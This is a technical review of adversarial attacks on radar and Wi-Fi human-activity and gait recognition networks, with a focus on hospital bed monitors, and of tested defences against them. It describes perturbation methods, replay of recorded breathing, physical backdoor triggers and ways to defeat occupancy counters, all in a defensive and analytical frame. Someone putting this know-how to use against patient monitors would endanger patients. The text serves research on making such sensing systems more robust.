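*Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Yang and Yang, 2026) concentrates on the hardest of these tasks, a targeted attack without access to the network. Yang and Yang work at Tianjin University and are not part of the GE team. Their networks recognise who is walking rather than what someone is doing, so a successful attack makes the system mistake one person for another chosen by the attacker.

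Six healthy volunteers each walked towards the radar and away from it ten times. The team turned the echoes into 4,755 one-second micro-Doppler spectrograms and used them to train seven networks, four of them general image classifiers and three designed for radar. The team then computed perturbations on each network, changing pixel values by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and tested them on all seven.

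Existing attacks transferred poorly, which Yang and Yang put down to two features of the data. People's walks are so similar that a perturbation aimed at one person easily drifts towards someone else. The differences between people also lie mainly in the traces of the swinging arms and legs, which take up a small part of the spectrogram. Their method starts from an iterative form of FGSM that carries over part of each gradient to the next step, and adds two main refinements:

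- It aims for the whole pattern of confidences that the network gives to the target person's real walks, including how much it thinks they resemble other people's. At each step it also moves away from one randomly chosen person other than the target.
- It finds the three regions of the spectrogram with the strongest gradients and computes the attack on these regions as well as on the full picture.

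The starting method had an average success rate of 20.5%. Used alone, the first refinement raised this to 30.9% and the second to 25.4%. Using both raised it to 35.5%. The best of the seven rival methods reached 28.5%.

These averages are inflated for all the methods, because one in seven of the results comes from attacking the same network on which the team computed the perturbation. Without those results, the new method succeeded about 24.5% of the time and its best rival about 17.6%.

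| Perturbation computed on | Success against a different image classifier | Success against a different radar network |
|---|---|---|
| General image classifier | 46% | 15% |
| Network designed for radar | 10% | 30% |

Perturbations transferred three to four times as well within a group as between groups. As in the Ghent experiments, an attacker benefits from guessing the right kind of network. Unlike any of the seven networks, the GE network slides short filters along a single series of readings, so a perturbation computed on a standard image classifier would probably not work well against it.

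The bound of 16 is 6.3% of the scale, while each GE bound was a smaller share of its class's range. Halving the bound to 8 reduced the average success rate from 35.5% to 21.4%. If attacks on the same network still always succeeded, they would account for 14.3 points of that 21.4%, and the success rate against other networks would be only about 8%. Doubling the bound from 16 to 32 raised the average only to 42.2%. Increasing the bound therefore helps a black-box attacker most when the bound is small, where the perturbation is hardest to see.

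Random noise did little to stop the attack. When Yang and Yang added noise to the finished adversarial examples, the average success rate stayed at about 36% with the signal 20 decibels above the noise, and fell to 32.5% at 10 decibels. However, they added the noise directly to the spectrogram, whereas noise in the radio signal would pass through several processing steps before reaching it.

The method is also slow, taking between 0.8 and 4.9 seconds to compute a perturbation for one spectrogram, depending on the network. Each spectrogram covers one second of walking, so for some of the networks an attacker would need faster hardware to keep up with a live signal.

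### Colours that no signal produces

Yang and Yang give their networks spectrograms as colour images. The software assigns a colour to each signal strength, from 0 down to −80 decibels, and stores it as amounts of red, green and blue. The attack can change these three amounts separately, so it can produce a colour that does not correspond to any signal strength. A system that passes signal strengths directly to the network would never receive such an input. Part of the attack's measured success may therefore depend on how the team stores its spectrograms.

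The Ghent frames have only one value per point, which avoids this problem, and the limits of 0.31 and 0.83 exclude values that never occur in the data. But a sequence can stay within both limits at every point and still be one that no moving hand would produce. Ozbulak and colleagues remark that small changes to a range–Doppler frame can make it invalid as radar data. This is one reason they prefer Grad-CAM to methods that disturb the input, but the same objection applies to their attacks.

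### How the recordings were divided

The Tianjin networks at first identified 95% to 99% of the walks correctly. Their spectrograms came from heavily overlapping stretches of signal, so near-copies of a test spectrogram could end up in the training set. When Yang and Yang trained on the first eight rounds of walking and tested on the last two, accuracy fell to between 72% and 84%, even though the same six people appeared in both sets.

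The GE team assigned each recording entirely to one half of the data or the other, so overlapping windows from the same recording could not end up in both. The network may still have learned the habits of particular volunteers. The drop in the Tianjin results suggests that the GE network would score below 92% on a new patient, even without an attack.

Under the stricter division, the attack's average success rate rose from 35.5% to 46.8%. Less accurate networks may be easier to fool, but they also make more mistakes without an attack. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the other five people, the networks would already assign between 3% and 6% of the unaltered walks to any given wrong person, which could account for some of the rise.

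### From volunteers to patients

None of these experiments included a hospital patient, a bed or an empty room. The Ghent volunteers made deliberate gestures in front of the sensor, each lasting two or three seconds. Breathing in bed, a small, slow movement that continues for hours, was the activity that best withstood the GE attacks. The image experiments included no similar movement, so they don't show whether breathing withstood the attacks because its signal is a regular wave or because the bound on the attacks was small.

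The errors also have different consequences. A smart home that confuses two swipes may switch on the wrong light. The closest hospital equivalent of the Tianjin attack would be one that makes a system record one patient's movements under another's name, which is a risk only if the hospital uses radar to identify people. Neither experiment measured how often an attack could hide that a patient had left the bed or stopped moving.

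The image studies are stronger evidence about the networks. Perturbations worked against networks with hundreds of thousands of weights and networks with tens of millions, on both frames and spectrograms, and on recordings of people who were not in the training data. The weakness that Yang and colleagues found is therefore unlikely to be specific to their small CNN. Perturbations transferred between networks much less reliably, at rates from 2% to 79% depending on the networks chosen.

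Attackers can also target a network's training. In *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that give training recordings the wrong labels, so that the network learns the mistakes. The Ghent and Tianjin attacks instead edit frames or spectrograms after the radar has recorded the movement. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, most earlier attacks on activity recognition likewise inject perturbations directly into the input data.

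## Whether the attack can be delivered to a working system

In the attacks described so far, researchers edited recorded data and fed it to a network. Someone attacking a radar monitor above a hospital bed would first have to get the changes into the monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) lists the places where an attacker could interfere with a system that recognises activity from Wi-Fi signals. The table adapts that list to a bed radar.

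| Entry point | What the attacker needs | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| The room | A transmitter or a moving object within the radar's view | The incoming signal, as it arrives |
| The sensor | Physical access to the unit | The voltage or the counts |
| The link from sensor to computer | Access to the cable or network, and a way past any encryption | The readings, their order and their timing |
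| Memory, before the software cuts the readings into windows | Control of software on the computer | The continuous series of readings |
| Memory, just before classification | The same control | Each window separately |
| The training data | A way to supply or relabel recordings | What the network learns |

At any of the first five points, a white-box attacker also needs the network's weights and some idea of what the patient is doing, in order to choose the right bound. They might learn what the patient is doing with their own radar, since *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* warns that a hidden radio sensor behind a wall can track people's habits.

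Yang and colleagues altered windows of radar data after processing, so their experiment corresponds to an attacker who can change data in the computer's memory just before classification. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes assume the same access, because full control of the network's input gives an upper limit on the damage. These results measure how fragile a network is, not how much an attacker in the room could achieve.

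### Replaying a recording is often easier

An attacker who can change the readings by 1.7 counts can usually also replace them entirely. They could record a patient sleeping and play the recording back after the patient has left the bed. They wouldn't need the network's weights or gradients, because the attack works when the network correctly classifies the recording as sleep.

The GE network correctly classified 93% of the windows from people lying in bed, and the majority vote was right for all six of these recordings. Replaying any of the six would therefore make a system that votes over two minutes report a person in bed. No comparable figure exists for a perturbation that makes an empty room look like a sleeping patient. An attacker who controls the computer could, more simply still, change the network's answer after it has been computed.

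A small perturbation could still be useful in some situations. Software can detect a looped recording by its exact repeats, which real sensor noise almost never produces. A perturbation also leaves the patient's own breathing in the signal, so a breathing rate calculated from it would stay roughly correct while the activity label was wrong. An attacker in the room can only add to the real echo, not delete it, and a small addition takes less power.

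However, leaving the signal almost intact is a disadvantage when an attacker wants to cause the error that most worries Yang and colleagues. If nobody is breathing in front of the radar, a change of 1.7 counts may make the network classify the signal as "lying on bed", but a separate calculation of breathing rate would probably still detect no breathing, which would contradict the network's result. A replayed recording would supply both the expected activity and a normal breathing rate.

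### Why overlapping windows conflict

Most readings belong to 256 windows, so an attack that computes a separate perturbation for each window will usually assign several different changes to the same reading. In this made-up example with windows of four readings, a plus means that the attack raises the reading and a minus means that it lowers it.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Reading 6 |
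|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | + | − | + | + | | |
| Window 2 | | + | + | − | + | |
| Window 3 | | | − | + | + | − |

No continuous signal contains all three perturbations, because reading 2 can't be both lower and higher than its original value, and the same conflict arises at readings 3 and 4.

In general, let δₛ,ᵢ be the change computed for the i-th reading of the window that starts at reading s, and let dₜ be the change that the attacker actually makes to reading t. The separate perturbations fit into one signal only if

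δₛ,ᵢ = dₛ₊ᵢ₋₁ for every window s and every position i

A two-minute recording has 945 windows of 256 readings, so attacking each window separately means choosing 945 × 256 = 241,920 changes. But the recording has only 1,200 readings, and the attacker can make only one change to each.

The more often the windows disagree, the more this weakens the attack. In the worst case, the signs computed for a reading in different windows are as unrelated as coin tosses, and the attacker's best choice is the sign that most of the windows share. With 256 windows, that sign matches a given window about 52.5% of the time, so matches outnumber mismatches by only 5% of the total. In the earlier linear example, the shift in the score would drop from 4.35 to about 0.22, which is no more than random noise typically achieves.

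The true loss is probably smaller, because neighbouring windows share 255 readings and a convolutional filter responds to a peak in the same way wherever it occurs. But the network's last layer has different weights for different positions, so raising a reading may increase the correct class's score when the reading is near the start of the window and lower it when near the end. Anyone with a trained network could measure this disagreement between windows by comparing the signs, but nobody appears to have done so.

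The conflict also depends on how far the window moves each time. If it moved by ten readings (one second), each reading would belong to about 26 windows. If it moved by 128 readings, each would belong to two, and if it moved by 256, the windows would not overlap and there would be no conflict. A manufacturer might choose a longer step to save computing time and unintentionally remove most of this obstacle to the attack.

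### Attackers who avoid the conflict

An attacker who intervenes after the software has cut the readings into windows can alter each window's copy of the readings separately. They have a tenth of a second for each window, which should be enough, because the graphics card in the Ghent gesture experiments ran about 200 BIM steps a second on inputs with nearly 2,000 times as many values. The 2020 experiment represents this attacker, but this is also the attacker who could most easily change the network's answer directly.

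Another way round the conflict is to compute one perturbation for the whole recording. The attacker looks for the changes d₁, d₂, … that maximise

Σₛ J(θ, xₛ + dₛ, y), with |dₜ| ≤ ε for every reading t

where xₛ is the window starting at reading s, dₛ is the part of the perturbation that falls within it, and the sum covers all the windows. The gradient for a reading is then the sum of its gradients in every window that contains it. BIM and PGD work as before, and the result is a single signal that could exist.

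This method needs the whole recording in advance. Someone altering stored data has it, but an attacker on a live system has to change each reading before the rest of its window has been recorded. To change the first reading in a window, they would have to predict the next 25.5 seconds. They might be able to predict regular breathing, but not when a patient will turn over. A universal perturbation would not require them to predict anything.

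No one appears to have published a test of a whole-recording perturbation on the GE data. The Wi-Fi experiments are no substitute, because Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used public datasets in which every sample is already cut out. They point out that tests on such datasets also miss the risk that an attacker with continuous access could gradually mislead a system that keeps learning while in use.

### Sending a signal through the air

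An attacker in the room does not need access to the hospital's computers, but has much less control over the readings. A regular breathing wave with the same standard deviation as the GE recordings spans about 120 counts. If the chest rises by 5 millimetres to produce that wave, a change of 1.7 counts corresponds to a movement of about 0.07 millimetres. The attacker would have to produce the equivalent of that movement, in the right direction, ten times a second.

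A transmitter would also have to stay synchronised with the radar. The radar's mixer responds to differences in frequency, so a transmitter that is off by one hertz, or about one part in six billion at 5.8 GHz, adds a ripple of one cycle a second instead of the computed changes.

Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, ran into the same difficulty with a different technology, scanners that build an image from radar echoes, like those that screen airport passengers. One radar scanned an object while a second transmitted false signals towards it. The low-cost hardware could not reliably keep the two synchronised, and the team often needed many trials to record one usable attack signal. They therefore measured genuine and false signals in the laboratory and combined them in a simulation. According to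 their review, only a few teams had demonstrated live attacks on this type of radar, all using custom-built equipment and all concerning the location of simple targets.

In the simulation, the attacker knew the scanner's timing and signals and tried to hide an object. Against five classical methods of building the image, the attacker needed an average of 0.23 times the power of the scanner's signal. Against five methods based on machine learning, the average was 4.6 times. One method, at 12.5 times, raised this average, but the other four still required 1.6 to 4.9 times. When Dorje and colleagues limited the attacker to a tenth of the scanner's power, all five learning-based methods produced images closer to the real object than to the blank picture the attacker wanted. These networks reconstruct images rather than choose between classes, so a network that recognises activities may not be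 as hard to fool.

### Interference that needs no synchronisation

In *IS-WARS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues transmitted a live attack against Wi-Fi activity recognition rather than radar. Two smartphones exchanged Wi-Fi packets in a room of 3 by 5 metres while volunteers moved around. The attacker used a small ZigBee transmitter, a low-power radio common in home automation, whose signal overlaps with Wi-Fi. The attacker did not know the network's weights, but listened to the Wi-Fi traffic and adjusted the interference to disturb the measurements without blocking many packets.

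| Condition | Packets received | Activities recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 88% | 93% |
| Ordinary ZigBee device | 49% | 76% |
| Attacker | 84% | 53% |
| Both | 47% | 59% |

The attack reduced accuracy by 40 percentage points. An ordinary device not tuned to cause errors reduced it by 17, so part of the damage may come from interference in general. The comparison isn't exact, because the two devices used different channels and power levels. Random guessing among the system's five activities would give 20% accuracy, well below the 53% that Huang and colleagues describe as close to random guessing.

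Resting was the easiest of the gentle activities to disrupt. The network misclassified 61% of the resting samples under attack, compared with less than half for waving, clapping, or pushing and pulling. Huang and colleagues explain that a resting person disturbs the Wi-Fi signal least, so added interference easily makes it look like movement. The GE results fit this explanation only partly, because the faint signal of an empty room was easy to disrupt but "lying on bed" was not.

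The team also tried a standard noise-reduction step, which left the disturbed signal almost ten times as far from the correct one as before. This result applies to their Wi-Fi data. The GE sensor works at 5.8 GHz and the ZigBee device at 2.4 GHz, so the sensor would not pick up the interference in the same way. No similar over-the-air test on a Doppler bed radar appears to have been published.

### Imitating a patient's breathing

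A moving object has an advantage over a transmitter because it reflects the radar's own wave and so is always on the right frequency. The GE team saw a moving object do this by accident when airflow from the heating moved a plastic mattress and produced a wave-like signal from an empty bed.

DeFusco describes a deliberate version in *Researchers Demonstrate How Wearable Devices Could Fake Vital Signs*, written for Yeshiva University's news service. Researchers from Yeshiva and three other universities recorded a person's chest movements with a millimetre-wave sensor. A second person then imitated those movements using a small vibrating device worn under their clothes. The wearer's own breathing interfered with the imitation, so the device had to measure that breathing and adjust continuously.

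The team tested eight participants over six months and reports a success rate of more than 80% in several scenarios. In the news account, DeFusco doesn't explain what counted as a success. In some scenarios, success may have meant passing as another person. Whether that is easier or harder than misleading a monitor depends on how strict the identity check is. The sensors measured breathing and heartbeat, and DeFusco mentions no test of activity recognition or of a Doppler sensor like GE's.

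The device produces a convincing breathing signal, whereas the 2020 attack made small changes. The signal might mislead any method of analysis, including a person looking at the plot. According to DeFusco, the false signals could make an ill patient appear healthy or set off false alarms.

### What happens when perturbations have to obey physical limits

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimated by calculation how much physical limits weaken an attack. They attacked six networks on three sets of Wi-Fi recordings, two of activities such as falling and walking, and one of people's gaits. Wi-Fi sensing measures many neighbouring frequencies at several antennas, and a real change in the room affects these measurements together. In the restricted version of the attack, they therefore smoothed each perturbation across frequencies and over time, and matched it to the normal relationship between the antennas.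 They also kept the altered data statistically similar to the originals.

They transmitted nothing. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Toronto activities | Nanyang activities | Nanyang gaits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no physical limits | 57.4% | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| PGD, with physical limits | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Universal perturbation, no limits | 61.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% |
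| Universal, realistic correlations only | 20.2% | 32.5% | 14.5% |
| Universal, averaged updates only | 41.5% | 33.2% | 20.4% |
| Universal, both | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The limits almost eliminated the PGD attack. For universal perturbations, the average success rate across the three datasets fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. Only part of this fall comes from the physics of radio waves. With realistic correlations alone, the average success rate was still 22.4%. The "averaged updates" condition changes how the attacker searches, by averaging over a batch of recordings instead of adjusting the perturbation to one at a time.

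The near-zero rates may also overstate the protection because of how the team searched for perturbations. They applied the limits after each step of the attack, which can undo much of that step's progress, and the finished perturbations looked like random noise. A search designed for smooth perturbations from the start might find more harmful ones. The limits are also relevant only if the attacker wants to imitate natural changes in the signal. The ZigBee transmitter lowered accuracy by 40 points in a real room without having to imitate them.

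The percentages also cannot be applied to the GE sensor. Its network receives one series of readings at one frequency, so there are no neighbouring frequencies or antennas for a perturbation to match. Only the limit on changes over time has a direct counterpart, and it would have to reflect how the GE sensor filters its signal. A test on Doppler data would need to model the path from the antenna to the counts and then compute perturbations that survive it.

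Two other results matter for an attacker who lacks the weights. Universal perturbations succeeded 36.7% of the time against the three small networks and 14.3% against the three large ones. The GE network is also small, but size may not fully explain the difference, because the small Wi-Fi networks also shared a first stage. With the signal 20 decibels above the perturbation, untargeted perturbations transferred 57% of the time between the small networks, 2% between the large ones, and less than 1% from small to large. As with the radar images, transfer worked best between similar networks.

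### Tampering with the training data

An attacker can also interfere before the system reaches the hospital. Bi, Singha and colleagues, in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, tested a backdoor, a hidden rule that a network learns from tampered training data. The network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Unlike with an adversarial example, the attacker creates the weakness during training instead of finding it in a finished network.

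The trigger was a sheet of aluminium, about the size of a credit card or slightly larger, attached to the body. The radar was a millimetre-wave sensor that measures distance and angle, unlike GE's plain Doppler sensor. Three people made six hand gestures, including pushing, pulling and swiping. The team trained the network on recordings from a hallway and carried out the attacks in a classroom.

With the best sheet placement and choice of training frames to alter, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. It still succeeded 82% of the time when the wearer hid the sheet under clothing, because radar waves pass through fabric. With neither choice optimised, the rate was 48%. The attack was better at making the system confuse similar gestures, such as a push and a pull, than different ones.

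These results required heavy tampering, with an injection rate of 0.4 for the poisoned samples. The tampering also lowered accuracy on unaltered gestures, from 99.4% to about 95% in the networks backdoored to turn a push into a pull, and to about 90% in those backdoored to turn a left swipe into a right one. Bi and colleagues consider this drop small enough for the attack to remain hidden, though a careful manufacturer might investigate it. They also describe physical adversarial signals for activity recognition as an unaddressed challenge, which is one reason they chose a passive sheet of metal.

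In a hospital, the attacker would have to supply training recordings and later put the trigger on the patient or near the bed. The experiment did not test a trigger on a bed or check whether bed rails and drip stands already in a room would set off the attack by mistake.

A simpler form of tampering changes only the recordings' labels. Singha and colleagues identify three ways this could happen: the people who collect and label the recordings could do it, a company could buy or download data that was already mislabelled, or it could hand the training to an outside firm that tampers with the data. Wrong labels are harder to spot in radar data than in photographs because a radar image of a push doesn't look obviously different from one of a pull. Someone passing on a copy of the public GE recordings could mislabel one just by renaming its file. A manufacturer could catch this by comparing its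 copy with the original download.

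## Defences that have been tested

Yang and colleagues did not test any defences on the GE network, though they wanted to find out whether defences designed for images would also protect time series. The closest published test of a defence uses radar spectrograms, and several others use Wi-Fi signals. The GE figures can also be used to calculate how well two simpler protections might work, but nobody appears to have tried either on the attacked recordings.

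### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, engineers train a network on adversarial examples with the correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the loss small on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted change to each example:

min over θ of E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i

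E is the average over the training examples, and the inner maximum represents the attack. In practice, engineers run PGD against the current weights, adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting examples, and repeat. If each attack takes 20 steps, training takes roughly 20 times as long as ordinary training. If the fragile-features account is right, the network stops relying on patterns that an attacker could reverse within the bound.

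A team at the University of Strathclyde tried this in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, using an open University of Glasgow dataset of 1,752 recordings of six activities: walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. The team trained a smaller and a larger CNN on half of the recordings and tested them on a quarter, or about 438. It kept the same proportions of activities in each part but does not report keeping each person's recordings together, so the same volunteers may appear in both training and testing. It attacked the CNNs using PGD with 20 steps, changing each spectrogram value by at most 0.1.

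The table gives the accuracy of both networks with and without the attack. "Shifted" training uses copies of the recordings moved slightly in time. The last two columns are for a different input, the cadence–velocity diagram, described below.

| Network | Training | Spectrogram, no attack | Spectrogram, PGD | Diagram, no attack | Diagram, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Standard | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% |
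| Larger | Adversarial | 79% | 20% | 87% | 81% |
| Larger | Shifted | 91% | 4% | 88% | 54% |
| Larger | Adversarial and shifted | 90% | 32% | 87% | 81% |
| Smaller | Standard | 89% | 0% | 85% | 27% |
| Smaller | Adversarial | 84% | 40% | 87% | 80% |
| Smaller | Shifted | 78% | 0% | 87% | 62% |
| Smaller | Adversarial and shifted | 84% | 35% | 88% | 81% |

With standard training, both networks misclassified every test spectrogram under attack, even though that training included added random noise as strong as the signal. Training with random noise therefore gave no protection against adversarial changes.

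Adversarial training helped, but not enough for a patient monitor. The larger network was still only 20% accurate under attack, barely better than the 17% or so it would get by always giving the same answer if the six activities were equally common. Adversarial training also lowered the two networks' accuracy without an attack by 7 and 5 percentage points.

Adversarial training also made the larger network more sensitive to timing. The team shifted each spectrogram by up to 20 steps of about 4 to 8 milliseconds and kept the most damaging shift. Accuracy fell to 76% with standard training and to 58% with adversarial training. The GE network should be less sensitive to such shifts, because the GE team trained it on windows that began at every possible reading.

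The defence did better against an attacker who had to use a substitute network. When both networks had standard training, perturbations computed on the smaller one reduced the larger one's accuracy from 86% to 39%. When the larger network had trained on both adversarial and shifted examples, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 86%. But it fell to about 70% if the substitute had also gone through adversarial training, so an outsider who suspects this defence would do better to apply it to the substitute too. Both networks were trained on the same recordings, which gave this attacker more help than most outsiders would have.

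Adapting the method to the GE data would create a problem because the bounds differ between classes. If engineers perturbed the turning windows by 25 counts and the breathing windows by 1.7, the network might learn to recognise turning by the size of the perturbation. A single bound would avoid this, but it would be either too small to matter for turning or large enough to mask the signal of an empty room.

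The nearest test on a medical task used Wi-Fi. In a 2023 conference poster, *Adversarial Attack and Defense for WiFi-based Apnea Detection System*, Ambalkar, Zhao and colleagues detected pauses in breathing with a router and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They filtered the signal, selected the frequencies most sensitive to breathing, and passed the result to a CNN, which was 85% accurate. PGD reduced accuracy to 29%, and an iterative attack that carries over part of each gradient to the next step reduced it to 25%. Adversarial training against the second attack brought accuracy back up to 51%.

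If the network chose only between apnea and normal breathing, and both were equally common, 51% would be no better than chance. The perturbations may also have been large. Ambalkar and colleagues used a bound of 0.8 without stating the units, so it can't be compared with a bound in counts. The result does show that measuring breathing, which withstood the GE attacks better than anything else, is not enough by itself to protect a network.

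### Replacing the spectrogram

The Strathclyde team had more success with a different input, the cadence–velocity diagram, which shows how strongly each speed recurs at each rate. It is made from a spectrogram, which has a row for each speed. The signal in a row changes as an arm or leg passes through that speed. A Fourier transform along the row finds the rhythms in these changes, and only the strength of each rhythm is kept. For someone walking, the swing of the legs would appear as a concentration at the rate of the steps.

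Discarding the phase removes most of the information about when each movement happened, so the network can't rely on a detail at one particular moment. With standard training, the diagram raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 58% on the larger network and 27% on the smaller one. Combined with adversarial training, it gave about 80% on both, with almost no loss of accuracy when there was no attack. Perturbations computed on one network also had little effect on the other, whose accuracy never fell below 77%.

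How much of this improvement is real depends on where the team computed the attack, which the paper does not make clear. In a fair test, the attacker changes the spectrogram and computes the gradient through both the Fourier transform and the network, which is easy because backpropagation works through a Fourier transform as it does through a network layer. If the team instead changed the finished diagram, the bound of 0.1 could be far stricter, making the defence look better than it is. For example, a Fourier transform that simply adds up a row of 128 points can turn changes of 0.1 in each point into a change of 12.8 in a single value of the diagram.

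A different scaling of the transform would make the gap smaller, and the attack had a clear effect on the smaller network, cutting its accuracy from 85% to 27%. But the 80% figure should count as provisional until someone repeats the test with larger bounds and with the gradient computed either from the spectrogram onward or from the radio signal itself.

Zhao and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea when they gave their support vector machine the strongest frequency in the Doppler signal. A CNN could take the whole spectrum as input, but the loss of timing would matter on a ward. A patient who stops breathing halfway through a window could produce nearly the same spectrum as one who starts breathing again halfway through.

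### Detecting the perturbation

A detector tries to spot altered inputs without changing the network. *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?*, presented by Shahriar, Wang and colleagues in June 2026, describes a detector for Wi-Fi sensing called NoiFi. It relies on the fact that a computed perturbation works only if each change is in the right place. Shuffling the changes destroys the effect without altering their sizes, whereas shuffling random noise only produces more random noise.

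NoiFi works in three steps:

- An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean signals, reconstructs the input. Subtracting the reconstruction leaves the noise η, including any perturbation.
- The detector shuffles the values of η to make five random versions. It passes η and the shuffled versions through the classifier under attack, as far as the layer before the final scores, which turns each into a list of 512 numbers.
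- It calculates the average distance between the list for η and the lists for the shuffled versions. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the input.

Written as a formula, with F for the part of the classifier used and ηⱼ for the shuffled versions, the score is

a = (1/5) Σⱼ ‖F(η) − F(ηⱼ)‖

Shahriar and colleagues tested a detector of adversarial inputs on Wi-Fi recordings of seven human activities and of eight movements by a robot arm. The detector scored an attacked input higher than a harmless one between 93% and 100% of the time, depending on the attack. Each check took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

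The results were weaker when the team set the threshold to keep false alarms below 1%. On human activities, the detector still caught nearly all the white-box BIM and PGD perturbations, but only 45 of 100 made with FGSM. Shahriar and colleagues say this is because FGSM is a weak attack and some of its perturbations do no harm. Yet FGSM fooled the classifier 72% of the time, so if both figures refer to the same 100 perturbations, at least 27 fooled the classifier without being caught.

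The harmless inputs in the main test were also unusual, because the team made them by shuffling the attack's own perturbations and adding them to clean recordings. This gave them the property that NoiFi uses to recognise harmless noise. In further tests with sudden spikes and short bursts of noise, the detector ranked BIM inputs correctly about 98% of the time. Interference in a hospital room can have more structure than these spikes and bursts. For example, the slow ripple from the plastic mattress in the GE room would lose its shape when shuffled, and the detector might mistake it for an attack.

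A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 34 false alarms per bed each day, because a day contains 3,375 non-overlapping windows of 25.6 seconds. The test produced no false alarms on 100 harmless inputs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it and the classifier together. Shahriar and colleagues simulated this with a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's score. The more weight the attack gave to avoiding detection, the less often it fooled the classifier, and the detector still recognised most of the successful attempts. This is a better test than most detectors get, but the same team designed both the defence and the attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences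 that had seemed to work. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes note that studies of Wi-Fi robustness often cover only particular networks or attacks and lack a standard way of testing, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Checking how much the signal varies

The GE team's 2016 system already included a simpler check, built for another purpose, which decided whether a room was occupied before the system tried to recognise an activity. It calculated the variance of the Doppler signal over a short window and compared it with the variance recorded in the empty room. Two counters then filtered out brief errors. Each window classed as occupied added one to the "occupied" counter and reset the "empty" counter to zero, and each window classed as empty did the reverse. The system changed its report only when one counter passed a threshold.

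The same calculation could detect the error that most worries Yang and colleagues, in which the network reports "lying on bed" when the room is empty. Under all three attacks, the standard deviation of the empty-room signals stayed below 5 counts, compared with 42.57 for a person lying in bed. A report of "lying on bed" from a signal that varies so little would therefore indicate an error.

A bounded attack can't do much about this. If no reading changes by more than ε, the standard deviation of a window can't change by more than ε either:

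s − ε ≤ s′ ≤ s + ε

where s is the standard deviation before the attack and s′ the one after it. With ε = 1.70 counts, a window from an empty room with a standard deviation of 4.76 counts can reach at most 6.46. A breathing window at 42.57 counts can't fall below 40.87. This holds for every possible perturbation within the bound, including those that nobody has thought of yet, and it needs no training.

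The threshold is hard to choose. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they pooled all the recordings of a class. If they did, a single window of quiet breathing might vary by much less than 42.57 counts. In the GE team's longer recordings, the noisiest stretches of an empty room had standard deviations of about 10 counts, and the quietest stretches of an occupied room had about 9. No threshold separates these cases even without an attack, and near the threshold a change of 1.7 counts could change the result. The overlap could be measured by calculating the standard deviation of each window in the public recordings.

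An attacker can also stop the system from ever changing its report by causing false results at regular intervals, because each contrary result resets a counter to zero. For example, if the system needs more than ten "empty" windows in a row to declare a bed empty, making one window in ten look occupied can keep the bed marked as occupied indefinitely. This would be hard to do by changing the variance within a small bound, but easy if the counters received the network's answers instead.

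An attacker could also adapt to a check that looks for breathing. Within a bound of 1.70 counts, they could add a regular ripple at a normal breathing rate, with a height of up to 2.2 counts at that frequency. Random noise like that of the empty room typically contributes about 0.6 counts at any one frequency, so software that picks the strongest rhythm might report a breathing rate. Real breathing with a standard deviation of 42.57 counts has a height of about 60 counts. The check would therefore have to require a minimum height as well as a rhythm, with the minimum low enough to include patients who breathe shallowly.

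None of these checks would stop a replayed recording of a sleeping patient, because the recording has the right variance, rhythm and height. But the checks would force an attacker to make a large change instead of a small one, which would remove the main advantage of an adversarial example.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee for a neural network. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and reports the most common answer. A small perturbation has little effect on that answer because the random noise is much larger. *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested smoothing and adversarial training on Wi-Fi sensing, but there appears to be no test of smoothing on Doppler time series.

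Cohen and colleagues proved how large a perturbation the method can withstand. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and that the network gives the most common class with probability p, where p is more than one half. The reported class then stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The theorem holds for any network and can't be improved without knowing more about the network than these probabilities.

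To find the noise needed on the GE data, divide the Euclidean length of the largest permitted perturbation by 2.33. For an empty room this gives

27.2 / 2.33 = 11.7 counts

| Class | Largest Euclidean length (counts) | Noise needed at p = 99% (counts) | Standard deviation of the signal (counts) | Noise ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 27.2 | 11.7 | 4.76 | 2.5 |
| Lying on bed | 27.2 | 11.7 | 42.57 | 0.27 |
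| Turning on bed | 406.9 | 175 | 166.42 | 1.05 |
| Walking in room | 67.7 | 29.1 | 12.56 | 2.3 |

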